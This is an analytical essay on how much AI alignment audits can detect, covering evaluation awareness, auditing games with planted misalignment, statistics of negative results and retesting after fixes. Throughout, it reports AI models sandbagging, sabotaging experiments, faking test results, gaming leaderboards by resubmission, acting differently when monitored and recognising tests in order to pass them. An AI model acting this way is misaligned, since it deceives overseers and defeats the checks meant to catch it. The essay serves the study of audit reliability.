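Recent models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asked which was which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted, but that assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

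Williams and colleagues found a starker contrast in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from several standard test sets as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

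How often models mention that they might be in a test is a poor guide to how often they suspect it. Anthropic reported a significant rise in such remarks for Claude Sonnet 5, but its system card for Claude Mythos 5 notes that the awareness is not always put into words. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found such remarks in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests or mentioned them less often.

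A model's recognition that it is being tested lowers the test's power only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that such awareness had influenced the results of some alignment tests. It shaped a choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But as cheema complains, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much it changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

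peralice tried a direct experiment, adding a line to one test to say that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly moved, from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if a 1% behaviour fell in the same proportion as Fable 5.2's shortcuts, the power of 300 episodes would drop from 95% to about 46%.

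Other evidence points the opposite way. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, and a wrong description moved the rate in the opposite direction from a correct one. This may explain peralice's result, since the added line hinted at the purpose of the test. Anthropic found both patterns in its readings of Mythos 5.1's internal states. Sometimes the model treated a situation as a test and behaved well, and sometimes it judged the environment to be fake and took an unauthorised action anyway.

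Tests that make models look worse than they are would lead to false blocks, which are a problem, but a smaller one for anyone concerned about power. These results also don't show what a misaligned model would do if it had a reason to hide its misalignment, since most models in these studies probably had no such reason.

### What more episodes can repair

The table shows the chance of at least one genuine sighting when a developer runs ten times as many episodes of the same kinds.

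| Situation | 300 episodes | 3,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour in 0.1% of episodes | 26% | 95% |
| Misbehaviour in 1%, with 20% coverage spread through the suite and graders that catch 80% | 38% | 99% |
| The same, but with only a 20% chance that the suite can trigger the behaviour at all | 18% | 20% |
| Misbehaviour in 1%, concentrated in a few of 30 groups of similar scenarios | 45% | 45% |
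| The model recognises every test and behaves well | 0% | 0% |

Running more episodes solves the problem of rare behaviour because each episode is another chance for it to appear. If the behaviour never appears in tests, however many episodes are run, detecting it takes a different kind of evidence.

One option is to make tests more like real use. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. In 13 cases, the frequency of a type of banned content changed by at least half after a release. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts correctly predicted seven. The simulation's worst forecast was for calculator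 hacking in GPT-5.4, which was 21 times as common as predicted, mostly because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

Testers write tempting scenarios to make rare misbehaviour more likely, but models can easily recognise these as tests. Replayed conversations are hard to recognise, but misbehaviour is as rare in them as in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate for the resulting bias. Even so, replaying old conversations doesn't test what a model would do with tools or powers that its predecessor lacked, and a strategic model might wait until it has them to misbehave.

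Records of real use avoid the problem of artificial settings and can reveal rare behavior. For example, Anthropic's internal monitoring caught workarounds in Fable 5.1 that were so rare that an audit of 4,100 sessions would probably have missed them all. But these records exist only once the model is in use. Internal use before public release limits the harm, but employees may never create the situation in which the model would misbehave.

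Evidence from a model's internals may help when its behaviour looks fine. In one coding session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 claimed that its new strategy had won in test runs. Anthropic's readings of its internal states indicated that it had run no tests and was inventing the result. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers changed a model's safety-related behaviour by altering the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness. Developers could use this method to estimate how much awareness distorts a test.

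However, Anthropic mostly applied its readings to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so it wasn't searching for misalignment that leaves no trace in behaviour. Kovařík and colleagues expect internal evidence to be harder for a model to fake than test behaviour, but not impossible. A developer can learn how well these methods work only by trying them on models it already knows are misaligned, so researchers plant misalignment in models and ask auditors to find it.

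## How often auditors find planted misalignment

Planting misalignment in models lets developers measure an audit's power by counting how many of those models the auditors catch. They can't work out the power from an ordinary audit, because a benign model and a misaligned model that the audit can't detect would produce the same clean transcripts.

### Senn's argument and the positive control

Drug researchers face the same problem when they try to show that a new treatment works as well as an existing one. Senn (1993), in *Inherent Difficulties with Active Control Equivalence Studies*, calls a trial competent if it can detect a difference between two treatments when one exists. A trial can lack competence without anyone running it knowing. For example, the standard drug might work for most patients but barely work for those who enrolled, and a useless new drug would then look just as good.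 The only convincing evidence that a trial is competent is that it found a difference, so a trial that finds none, as its sponsors hoped, gives no proof that it was competent.

Senn sets this out in a small probability model that carries over to audits. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be benign or misaligned, and that its audit is equally likely to be competent or not. A competent audit flags 95% of misaligned models. An incompetent one flags 5% of them, which is also the share of benign models that either kind of audit flags. After a clean audit, the probability that the model is benign is

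0.5 × 0.95 ÷ [0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95)] = 66%

If the developer knew that the audit was competent, the figure would be 95%. If the audit's competence remained in doubt, raising the power of a competent audit from 95% to 100% would lift the figure only from 66% to 67%. So the developer gains far more from finding out whether the audit works than from raising its power. A clean result can't show that the audit works. If the model is misaligned, a clean result lowers the chance that the audit was competent from 50% to 5%.

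Senn argues that swapping the null and alternative hypotheses does not solve the problem. A rule-out standard therefore needs the same evidence of competence as a rule-in standard.

Laboratories check a test with a positive control, a sample they know contains the target substance. If the test misses it, a negative result on any other sample means little. A model with planted misalignment can serve as a positive control for an audit. This doesn't fully answer Senn, because catching one misaligned model shows only that the audit can catch models like that one.

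### A game with one model and four teams

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) reports an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The model had learned to do whatever it believed would score well with the automated system that rates responses during training. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

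Three of the four teams succeeded, but all of them examined the same model, so the result is very limited evidence of what share of misaligned models a team would catch. It is better evidence of how often teams would catch this particular model. The result also suggests that access matters a great deal, since an auditor who can search the training data may find the objective described there.

### AuditBench

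In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so they could repeat the exercise many times. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and presenting faked solutions to impossible programming problems. They trained each behaviour into the open model Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, which gave 56 models, and trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked.

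The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model instructed to identify the behaviour planted in each model. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them matched. The team did 16 runs per model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 runs per set. Every set included ordinary chat, and the table shows the results for some of the tools added to it.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Runs that identified the behaviour |
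|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| A version of the model with its internal state pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Batches of user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Batches of raw text continued by the model | 58.0% |

Petri is an automated tool that turns short instructions into long test conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it with its 106 default instructions, which mostly set up opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, and few of the planted behaviours were of that kind. Anthropic uses a version of Petri in its release audits, but Petri's low score in this test doesn't mean those audits would do equally badly.

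Some tools made investigations worse because of how the investigator used them. When it had the Petri summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of those runs it tested ideas taken from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Models pushed towards honesty often described misalignment they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. In two thirds of the runs that offered a simple text-completion tool, the investigator never used it. The most successful tool worked better partly because a second model wrote the prompts instead of the investigator.

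The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. The best tool raised the success rate to 86.6% on the easiest group, but no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest. Testing an audit only on the easiest group would therefore greatly overstate its power.

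Detection rates also varied widely between behaviours. Ordinary chat exposed excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to mistaken users in only 17. With the Petri summaries, the counts were 37 and 41. These differences affect how much a developer gains by repeating an audit. If every run had the same 35.5% chance of exposing the behaviour, three runs would find it 73% of the time. But one model's hostility to AI regulation came to light in only one of 16 chat runs, and at that rate three runs would find it about 18% of the time. Two of the tools raised the count for that model to 15 of 16, a far larger gain than repeating the chat audit would bring.

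These figures only approximate the power of a release test. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so AuditBench provides no false-block rate. An investigator that accused every model of something could do well on it, and with ten guesses it could include a few that had no evidence behind them. The scoring is harsh in other ways. A developer deciding whether to ship needs to know that something is seriously wrong, which may be easier than naming it. Llama also has faults that weren't planted, and investigators got no credit for reporting them.

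### Games that include benign models

The UK AI Security Institute ran a game that could measure both errors. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models for another to audit. A sandbagging model hides what it can do so that it might appear too weak to be dangerous. Two of the five models sandbagged on some tests, and three were benign. Some of the models also had odd but harmless habits that could mislead an auditor.

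In the first phase the auditors had 160 person-hours. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and examined the models' internal states, but they couldn't train the models. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and flagged all three benign models, so they classified only one of the five correctly. A flag was, if anything, evidence that a model was benign. Their report recommended only the missed sandbagger for deployment, so a developer who followed it would have made one false approval and three false blocks.

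The second phase gave the auditors another 80 person-hours and let them train the models. The auditors classified two of the five correctly, this time identifying the sandbagger they had missed. Training a model on a single correct answer to a test question helped most, and it brought out the full ability of every sandbagger. It sometimes improved benign models too, so it worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. A developer that only wants an accurate measure of a model's abilities might not need to know whether the model had been sandbagging.

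Taylor and colleagues warn that one team of auditors and ten models, five of them from an easier practice game, are too few to estimate detection rates. The main game shows that capable people with several weeks of combined working time can do badly on both kinds of error, but not how often they would.

Auditing worked much better in an Anthropic experiment a month later, reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The team trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. They added two benign models and ran a lighter version of the company's release audit, with about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who carries out the real audits had two hours to judge the results and classified all five models correctly. He put the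 chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

On its own, the automated part of the audit would have caught only one saboteur. The sabotage nearly always showed up in its scores for individual transcripts, but the evidence was lost when the system averaged and summarised thousands of them, because all five models also misbehaved erratically. Two saboteurs had average scores no worse than those of the benign models. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the averages would have exposed every saboteur if they had been compared with those of the released version of Sonnet 4.5, which behaves better. But the benign models also scored much worse than the released version, so a cut-off based on it could have blocked them too.

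| Audit | Misaligned models caught | Benign models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging game, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Overt saboteurs, automated audit alone | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Overt saboteurs, automated audit and human | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

With so few models, even a perfect score is weak evidence. The models are not random samples of misaligned and benign models. If they were, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would be 29% to 100% after three catches out of three, and 1% to 99% after one catch out of two. No flags on two benign models would still be compatible with a false block rate as high as 84%. To show with 95% confidence that an audit catches at least 90% of some kind of misaligned model, the auditors would need to catch 29 out of 29. AuditBench has more models than that, but they cover only 14 behaviours.

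### How far the rates have moved

By April 2026, Anthropic had tested its auditing methods on deliberately misaligned models in four exercises. In the latest exercise, the audit missed the misalignment. The model did harm only in circumstances that neither the audit nor the company's ordinary internal use had created, although Anthropic's separate monitoring system did detect the behaviour. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos* (2026), took the miss as confirmation that fairly simple strategies would let a misaligned model pass every test, if it could find one during training without being noticed. He still agreed with Anthropic about the alignment of the model it was then releasing.

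Anthropic counts its earlier exercises as successes, though the results were mixed. In one, its automated audit identified seven of ten odd behaviours that researchers had given an older Claude model through written instructions. In another, the audit ranked four subtly misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 as less aligned than the models they were compared with. A short manual review then found highly concerning deception in all four. It also found concerning behaviour, though less of it, in all four comparison models because of how Anthropic had trained them. The second exercise is good evidence that the audit can rank models, but it doesn't establish how misaligned a model must be before a developer should block it.

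In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of models with known planted behaviours to train a small add-on that makes a model describe what it learned in training. An investigator with this tool identified the planted behaviour in 59% of AuditBench runs, against 53% for the next best method in their comparison. The corrected AuditBench results put the best older tool at 58.0%, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable and the real gain may be small.

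The add-on's results also show why detection rates should be reported with false-alarm rates. Shenoy and colleagues report that it often attributes behaviours to models that don't have them. When they applied it to the two UK sandbaggers, 33.0% of the answers described something like sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of the answers from AuditBench models that did not sandbag. The sandbaggers were therefore only about twice as likely to produce such an answer. This is still some progress, because the methods in the original game did not reliably detect the two sandbaggers.

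*WaXup* (2026), a November paper on training models to describe themselves, tests its method on smaller versions of the AuditBench models. It measures how often a model reports its planted behaviour, not how often an investigator finds it. The best published rates for complete audits on this benchmark have therefore hardly changed since February.

The investigator has hardly changed either. Shenoy and colleagues used the benchmark's standard one, though much stronger models are now available. A stronger investigator would probably use its tools better and be less easily distracted. Sheshadri and colleagues found that support for using a tool, such as a second model that writes the prompts, mattered as much as the tool itself, and they say this support may matter less as investigators become more capable. It is less clear how much a stronger investigator would help with the hardest models,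 because there the tools added almost nothing to ordinary chat. This can't be determined from the outside evaluations OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra. An audit of a newly trained model produces findings but no detection rate, because nobody knows the model's true disposition.

### Are planted behaviours a fair test?

A detection rate measured on planted misalignment applies to real misalignment only if the two are about equally hard to find. There are good reasons to doubt that they are, some suggesting that planted misalignment is easier to find and others that it is harder.

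Planted behaviours may be easier to find because researchers usually add them with brief, narrow training at the end. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's internals, whereas misalignment that developed over a whole training run might be more spread out. Shenoy and colleagues have some evidence for this. Their add-on got models to report two planted behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when the behaviour had been added recently, but in 8% and 10% when it was already in the model they had built the add-on on. A developer auditing its own new model is probably closer to the second case, because it has no clean copy to compare the model with.

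Planting misalignment can also introduce unintended flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues found that in 20.3% of the transcripts from their first set of models, the model wrote the user's next message after its own. The cause was a mistake in the training data, so they retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. An investigator might have learned to recognise tampered models by this flaw without finding the planted misalignment.

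The choice of test model affects how often auditors find planted misalignment. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examines medical models with planted biases about race or gender. Auditors using only prompts found the bias more often in models that stated it more readily, with a correlation of 0.79. Researchers could therefore make an audit's measured power much higher just by planting behaviours in a way that makes models talk about them.

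Natural misalignment may instead be easier to find than planted misalignment, because no designer is trying to defeat the audit. In the sandbagging game, the team that built the models was working against the auditors. Taylor and colleagues note that training a model directly to underperform removes a source of evidence, because the model doesn't need to reason about its strategy in writing. A model that learned to sandbag by itself might reason about it in writing. They add that such a model might also be harder to catch if it adapted to attempts to draw out its abilities.

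Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) offers some support for the more hopeful view. The company has deliberately tried to produce misaligned models, and has not found that small changes to its normal training readily make a model coherently or subtly misaligned. But it did this work on Claude Sonnet 4 models, and it says the much greater abilities of its newer models limit its confidence that the finding still holds. Because training tends to penalise visible misbehaviour, Anthropic also expects that any coherent misalignment that survives training is more likely to be careful and covert. Coherent misalignment would still have more opportunities to show than misalignment confined to a narrow set of situations, and Anthropic accepts that its audits provide less evidence about the narrow kind.

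These arguments don't provide a factor for converting detection rates on planted models into rates on real ones. A sensible approach is to interpret each result according to how hard the planted case was. Missing a model that makes no effort to hide is bad news, which is why the automated audit's failure to flag two of the three overt saboteurs matters. Missing a model designed to be hard to find is less alarming, and catching an obvious one is only mildly reassuring. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing audits on models trained in many ways, since nobody knows which of them future misaligned models will resemble.

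Misalignment that nobody planted provides a more direct check, though the cases that never come to light can't be counted. In September 2026, Anthropic described incidents in which its models took offensive actions on the real internet while working on cybersecurity exercises. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the real setting plainer, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still went ahead. Anthropic called the actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models were trying to solve the exercises throughout. Its audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe, although nobody had designed the behaviour to be hard to find.

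## How a failure to detect becomes an approval

When an audit misses a misaligned model, the developer gets the same clean result that a benign model would have given. Under a rule-in standard, that is enough to ship. A weak test will probably turn up too little to reject the null hypothesis that the model is benign. Because the default is to ship, the developer releases the model and states in the release document that testers found no misalignment. Everyone has followed the rule, but a reader who takes that statement as a discovery about the model is mistaken, because almost any model would pass a weak enough test.

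### Shrinking the sample

In the earlier example, a judge flagged a benign model in 0.1% of episodes and a misaligned one in 1%. With 300 episodes, the rule-in developer shipped 19.8% of misaligned models. Suppose it now has time for only 50 episodes. A benign model has a 4.9% chance of getting at least one flag, so the developer can block at the first flag and still keep false blocks under 5%. But a misaligned model has a 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, chance of getting no flags and being shipped. That chance rises to 90.4% with ten episodes and 100% with none.

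| Episodes | Misaligned models shipped, rule-in | Benign models shipped, rule-in | Misaligned models shipped, rule-out | Benign models shipped, rule-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 19.8% | 96.3% | 4.9% | 74.1% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 95.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The rule-out developer needs 299 clean episodes to meet its 5% level, so with a smaller test it ships no model, benign or misaligned. The rule-in developer would notice no loss from cutting its test, because it can report the same 5% level at every sample size, including zero.

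A longer test can also produce more false approvals. From 52 episodes, the 5% limit requires the rule-in developer to see a second flag before blocking a model. At 100 episodes, the developer ships 73.6% of misaligned models, more than at 50.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to train bad behaviour out of small open models, and added a check for damage to the models' general abilities. The check rejected a training method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on some ability test lay entirely below the untrained model's. On a 200-prompt test of following instructions, scores fell under all ten winning methods, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. All ten still passed, because the check failed a method only if the drop exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. The main text describes the winning methods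 as preserving general capability, but an appendix explains that the check rules out a collapse without certifying that capability is unchanged. The fact that scores fell under all ten methods also suggests a real loss of ability, which a check on one method at a time can easily miss.

### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule gives the value of a pass. The odds that the model is misaligned are multiplied by a likelihood ratio, the chance that a misaligned model passes divided by the chance that a benign one does:

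(1 − power) ÷ (1 − false block rate)

Suppose that one candidate model in ten is misaligned and that the test wrongly blocks 5% of benign models. If the test has 35% power, a misaligned model is 0.68 times as likely to pass as a benign one (0.65 ÷ 0.95), and a pass lowers the probability of misalignment only from 10% to 7.1%. With 95% power, a pass lowers it to 0.6%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how common misaligned models are, but 35% is close to the rate at which AuditBench's investigator identified planted behaviours using chat alone.

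| Power | A pass multiplies the odds of misalignment by | Probability of misalignment after a pass | Probability of misalignment after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.05 | 10.5% | 0% |
| 5% | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 35% | 0.68 | 7.1% | 44% |
| 80% | 0.21 | 2.3% | 64% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.6% | 68% |

If a test has 35% power, failing it multiplies the odds that a model is misaligned by seven, while passing it cuts those odds by about a third. A weak test can therefore give good grounds for blocking a model but not for shipping one.

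If a test's power exceeds its false block rate, a pass is always some evidence that the model is benign, because a misaligned model is less likely to pass than a benign one. Critics of alignment testing sometimes say that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence, which would make every clean audit worthless. Taken literally, that is wrong, but the strength of the evidence depends on the test's power, and at 35% power the critics are nearly right in practice.

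They are entirely right in two cases. A pass is no evidence of alignment if a misaligned model recognises every test and behaves exactly as a benign one would. If it instead avoids even the ordinary mistakes that get benign models flagged, the test's power falls below the false block rate, and a pass counts slightly against the model, as in the table's first row.

The two sides, then, usually differ in their unstated estimates of the test's power. A forum post, *calibrating alignment evals*, criticizes alignment tests for coming without such a figure, and argues that a 97% pass rate means something very different at 60% sensitivity than at 99%. If the 97% is the share of episodes in which graders saw nothing wrong, and they raise no false alarms, the true rate of misbehaviour is 5% at 60% sensitivity and about 3% at 99%.

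Several weak tests can add up to a strong one. Eight passes at 35% power are slightly stronger evidence than a single pass at 95%, provided that the tests are independent and the model has to pass them all. However, about a third of benign models would fail at least one of the eight. Independence is also hard to achieve, because audits that share an investigator or a set of scenarios tend to miss the same models.

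### Mayo's rule for negative results

Turning a likelihood ratio into a probability requires a guess at how common misaligned models are. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *Increasing Public Participation in Controversies Involving Hazards* (1985), offers a way to interpret negative results without that guess. Her example was the contraceptive pill. In 1966 an advisory committee to the US Food and Drug Administration reported "no adequate scientific data, at this time, proving these compounds unsafe". A trial in Puerto Rico, which ran from 1961 to 1969, randomly assigned about 10,000 women to the pill or to another method. Nine of the roughly 5,000 women on the pill developed a clotting disease, compared with eight in the other group. The investigators reported no significant difference in risk, and people often cited the trial to counter studies that had found a danger.

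Mayo asks what the trial could have detected. If the pill caused two extra cases per 1,000 women, a difference as small as the one observed would turn up only 2% of the time, so the trial is good evidence against a risk that large. If the pill caused two extra cases per 10,000, a difference that small would turn up half the time, so the trial can't exclude that risk. To exclude one extra case per 10,000, the trial would have needed about a million women in each group.

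In general, a negative result is evidence only against effects that the test would probably have found. Mayo compares a test with no power to a bathroom scale stuck at 125 pounds. Someone who weighed 125 last week and sees 125 on that scale today has learned nothing about whether they gained weight. If a working scale that shows whole pounds still reads 125, that is poor evidence against a gain of half a pound, fairly good evidence against a gain of one pound and better evidence against a gain of ten.

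For a release test, the rule turns "no misalignment found" into a numerical claim. Fifty episodes without a flag are good evidence, at the 5% level, against a model that would be flagged in 5.8% or more of such episodes. Ten episodes without a flag rule out only rates of 26% or more. Neither result is much evidence against the 1% model in the example.

Mayo also separates the question of how small a risk is worth worrying about, which is a matter of values, from whether a given study could have detected a risk of that size, which is a matter of fact. Public arguments tend to mix the two up. A developer and its critics could disagree completely about acceptable risk and still agree that 50 episodes can't exclude a 1% rate.

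Recent experiments show how little a clean result from a few runs can rule out. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed 12 models in a fictional AI company that was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 made a covert change in one. The other ten models did nothing covert in 20 runs each, but a model that sabotaged the experiment 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of showing no sabotage in 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues add that they tailored the scenario to some of the models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low rate in another model may only mean that they had not found the version that would lead it to sabotage the experiment.

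The rule applies to kinds of misbehaviour as well as rates. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on Anthropic's older tests for blackmail and similar acts. In the new scenario, it blocked or altered the experiment without permission in eight of 20 runs, though it told the team each time. The older result was good evidence that it would not blackmail anyone in similar scenarios, but only weak evidence about other unauthorised acts.

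### Patching a failed model and testing it again

So far each model has faced one test, but in practice a developer whose model fails will usually try to fix it and test again. Suppose each test has 35% power and is independent of the others, and each patch leaves the misalignment in place. A misaligned model then has a 65% chance of passing the first time, an 88% chance of passing within two tries and a 95.7% chance of passing within three, since it is stopped only if it fails all three (0.35³, or 4.3%). Learning only that a model passed within three tries lowers the probability of misalignment from 10% to 9.6%. Each test would need about 70% power for three tries to stop as many misaligned models as a single test at 35%.

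A model's full audit history is much more informative than its final result. With the same figures as before, a model that failed once, got a useless patch and then passed has a 35% probability of being misaligned. After two failures and a pass, the probability is 79%. A reader whose release document describes only the final audit would estimate 7.1%.

Real patches sometimes work. If the patch removes the misalignment half the time, the probability of misalignment after one failure and one pass is 16%, still more than double the figure for a model that passed at the first attempt. The patch would have to work about 77% of the time for the two results to be equally reassuring. In the worst case, the patch teaches the model to pass without changing its disposition. The second test then flags a misaligned model no more often than an aligned one, so a pass leaves the probability at 44%, the same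 as after the failure.

Some of the AI agents in the project run by Chen and colleagues retested models without patching them first. Of 39 confirmed cases of cheating, 26 consisted of submitting the same model again in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". It seldom worked, but the only cheating submission to reach the top three on a leaderboard was a resubmitted model that scored well by luck.

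A developer can avoid the problem by scrapping the failed model. The forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* describes a developer with a list of training ideas, 90% of which produce misaligned models, and a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. If the developer discards each model that fails and trains a new one with another idea, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned, by Bayes' rule, because each attempt is independent. If the developer instead penalizes the model during training for failing the test, the post estimates that the chance would stay at about 10%. Training would then mostly turn detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment. The 50% figure follows from the set-up, but the post presents the 10% figure as a guess about how training behaves.

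Scrapping models is expensive, since the developer in this example would train between five and six for each one that passes. One commenter also objected that training ideas are unlikely to succeed or fail independently. If alignment is so hard that none of the ideas on the list work, a developer who keeps training and testing new models will eventually ship a misaligned one that passed by chance. The post acknowledges that if only 1% of models were aligned, and they were only twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass would raise the chance of alignment to just 2%.

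### Does training against a test weaken it?

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to stop its models from resorting to blackmail. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three kinds of scenario, designed to elicit blackmail, sabotage of research or the framing of someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Training it on examples of good behaviour in thousands of similar generated scenarios cut the rate to 15%. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%.

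However, this training did not reduce misalignment on automated audits that were unlike the training data. Kutasov and colleagues call such fixes risky because they make misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. The loss of power is large. If an auditor used ten such scenarios and each were an independent trial, the chance of catching the model at least once would be 92% at a 22% rate and about 10% at a 1% rate.

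Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios of this type. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in situations very unlike those scenarios it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5.

The team got better results by writing conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, and training on those instead. This matched the best result on the original scenarios with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better on a broader alignment assessment. The low score was more believable because nothing in the training resembled the test.

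That result may not hold everywhere. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that, in a model similar to o4-mini, the effects of an extra stage of training on documents about AI behaviour did not carry over to more realistic alignment tests.

Chen and colleagues' project is the main evidence on the other side. Their agents optimised small models against three to five safety benchmarks at once, without access to the test questions. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour studied, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that was kept hidden from the agents, and the methods chosen for further testing nearly always did better in open-ended audits too. When the agents optimised against a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. Whether improvements carry over therefore seems to depend on how varied the tests are and how closely the training copies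 them. But the misbehaviours studied were mostly well-known faults in models that had no incentive to hide them.

A model that has such a reason may respond differently. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) trained a purpose-built test model to follow company policies that conflicted with its goal of helping users, and rewarded it only in episodes it could tell were monitored. The gap between its monitored and unmonitored compliance grew from 1–18 percentage points to 43–95. Control models without the built-in traits mostly developed no such gap, so the training amplified a tendency that was already there. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) similarly warns that repeated safety training after failed tests can overfit a model to those tests and might even teach it to hide its misalignment.

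It is hard to know from outside a company which of these has happened. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can easily tell whether developers' training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that the developers report.

The obvious protection is to keep some tests out of training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the forum post on misalignment detectors, points out that ordinary training already includes many rough measures of good behaviour, so the useful question is which ones to hold back. That choice determines how well a developer can measure alignment afterwards.

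Anthropic describes a three-part division of this kind. It does not train on its audits and monitoring or use them to tune fixes. When they reveal a problem, staff build a small separate test that recreates it, tune the fix against that test, and draw the training data from a third source. For some problems, including a tendency to whistleblow, the company has chosen not to make a fix because it does not understand the cause well enough. It acknowledges that repeatedly adjusting a model against a test can overfit the model even without training on the test directly, but judges this risk to be low for Claude Mythos Preview.

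This division should stop a fix from teaching the model the audit's particular scenarios. It does less to address repeated tries, because each rerun of the audit after a fix still gives a misaligned model another chance to pass. Readers could account for these extra chances if release documents listed each audit the model had failed and what the developer changed afterward.

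## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews as a case

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published a series of written arguments about the risk from misalignment in its models, and METR has reviewed several of them. Anthropic argues that the risk is low instead of leaving others to show that it is high, which resembles a rule-out standard. But much of its evidence is that tests found nothing, which is weak evidence if the tests had little power to detect a problem.

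Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first of these documents, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice. Anthropic's policy would require an "affirmative case" once a model passed a capability threshold that none had yet reached. In it, the company would have to identify the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. In February 2026 Anthropic prepared a similar report for Claude Opus 4.6. The August 2026 Risk Report covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2.

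| Report | Main models | Anthropic's rating of the risk | METR's view of the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
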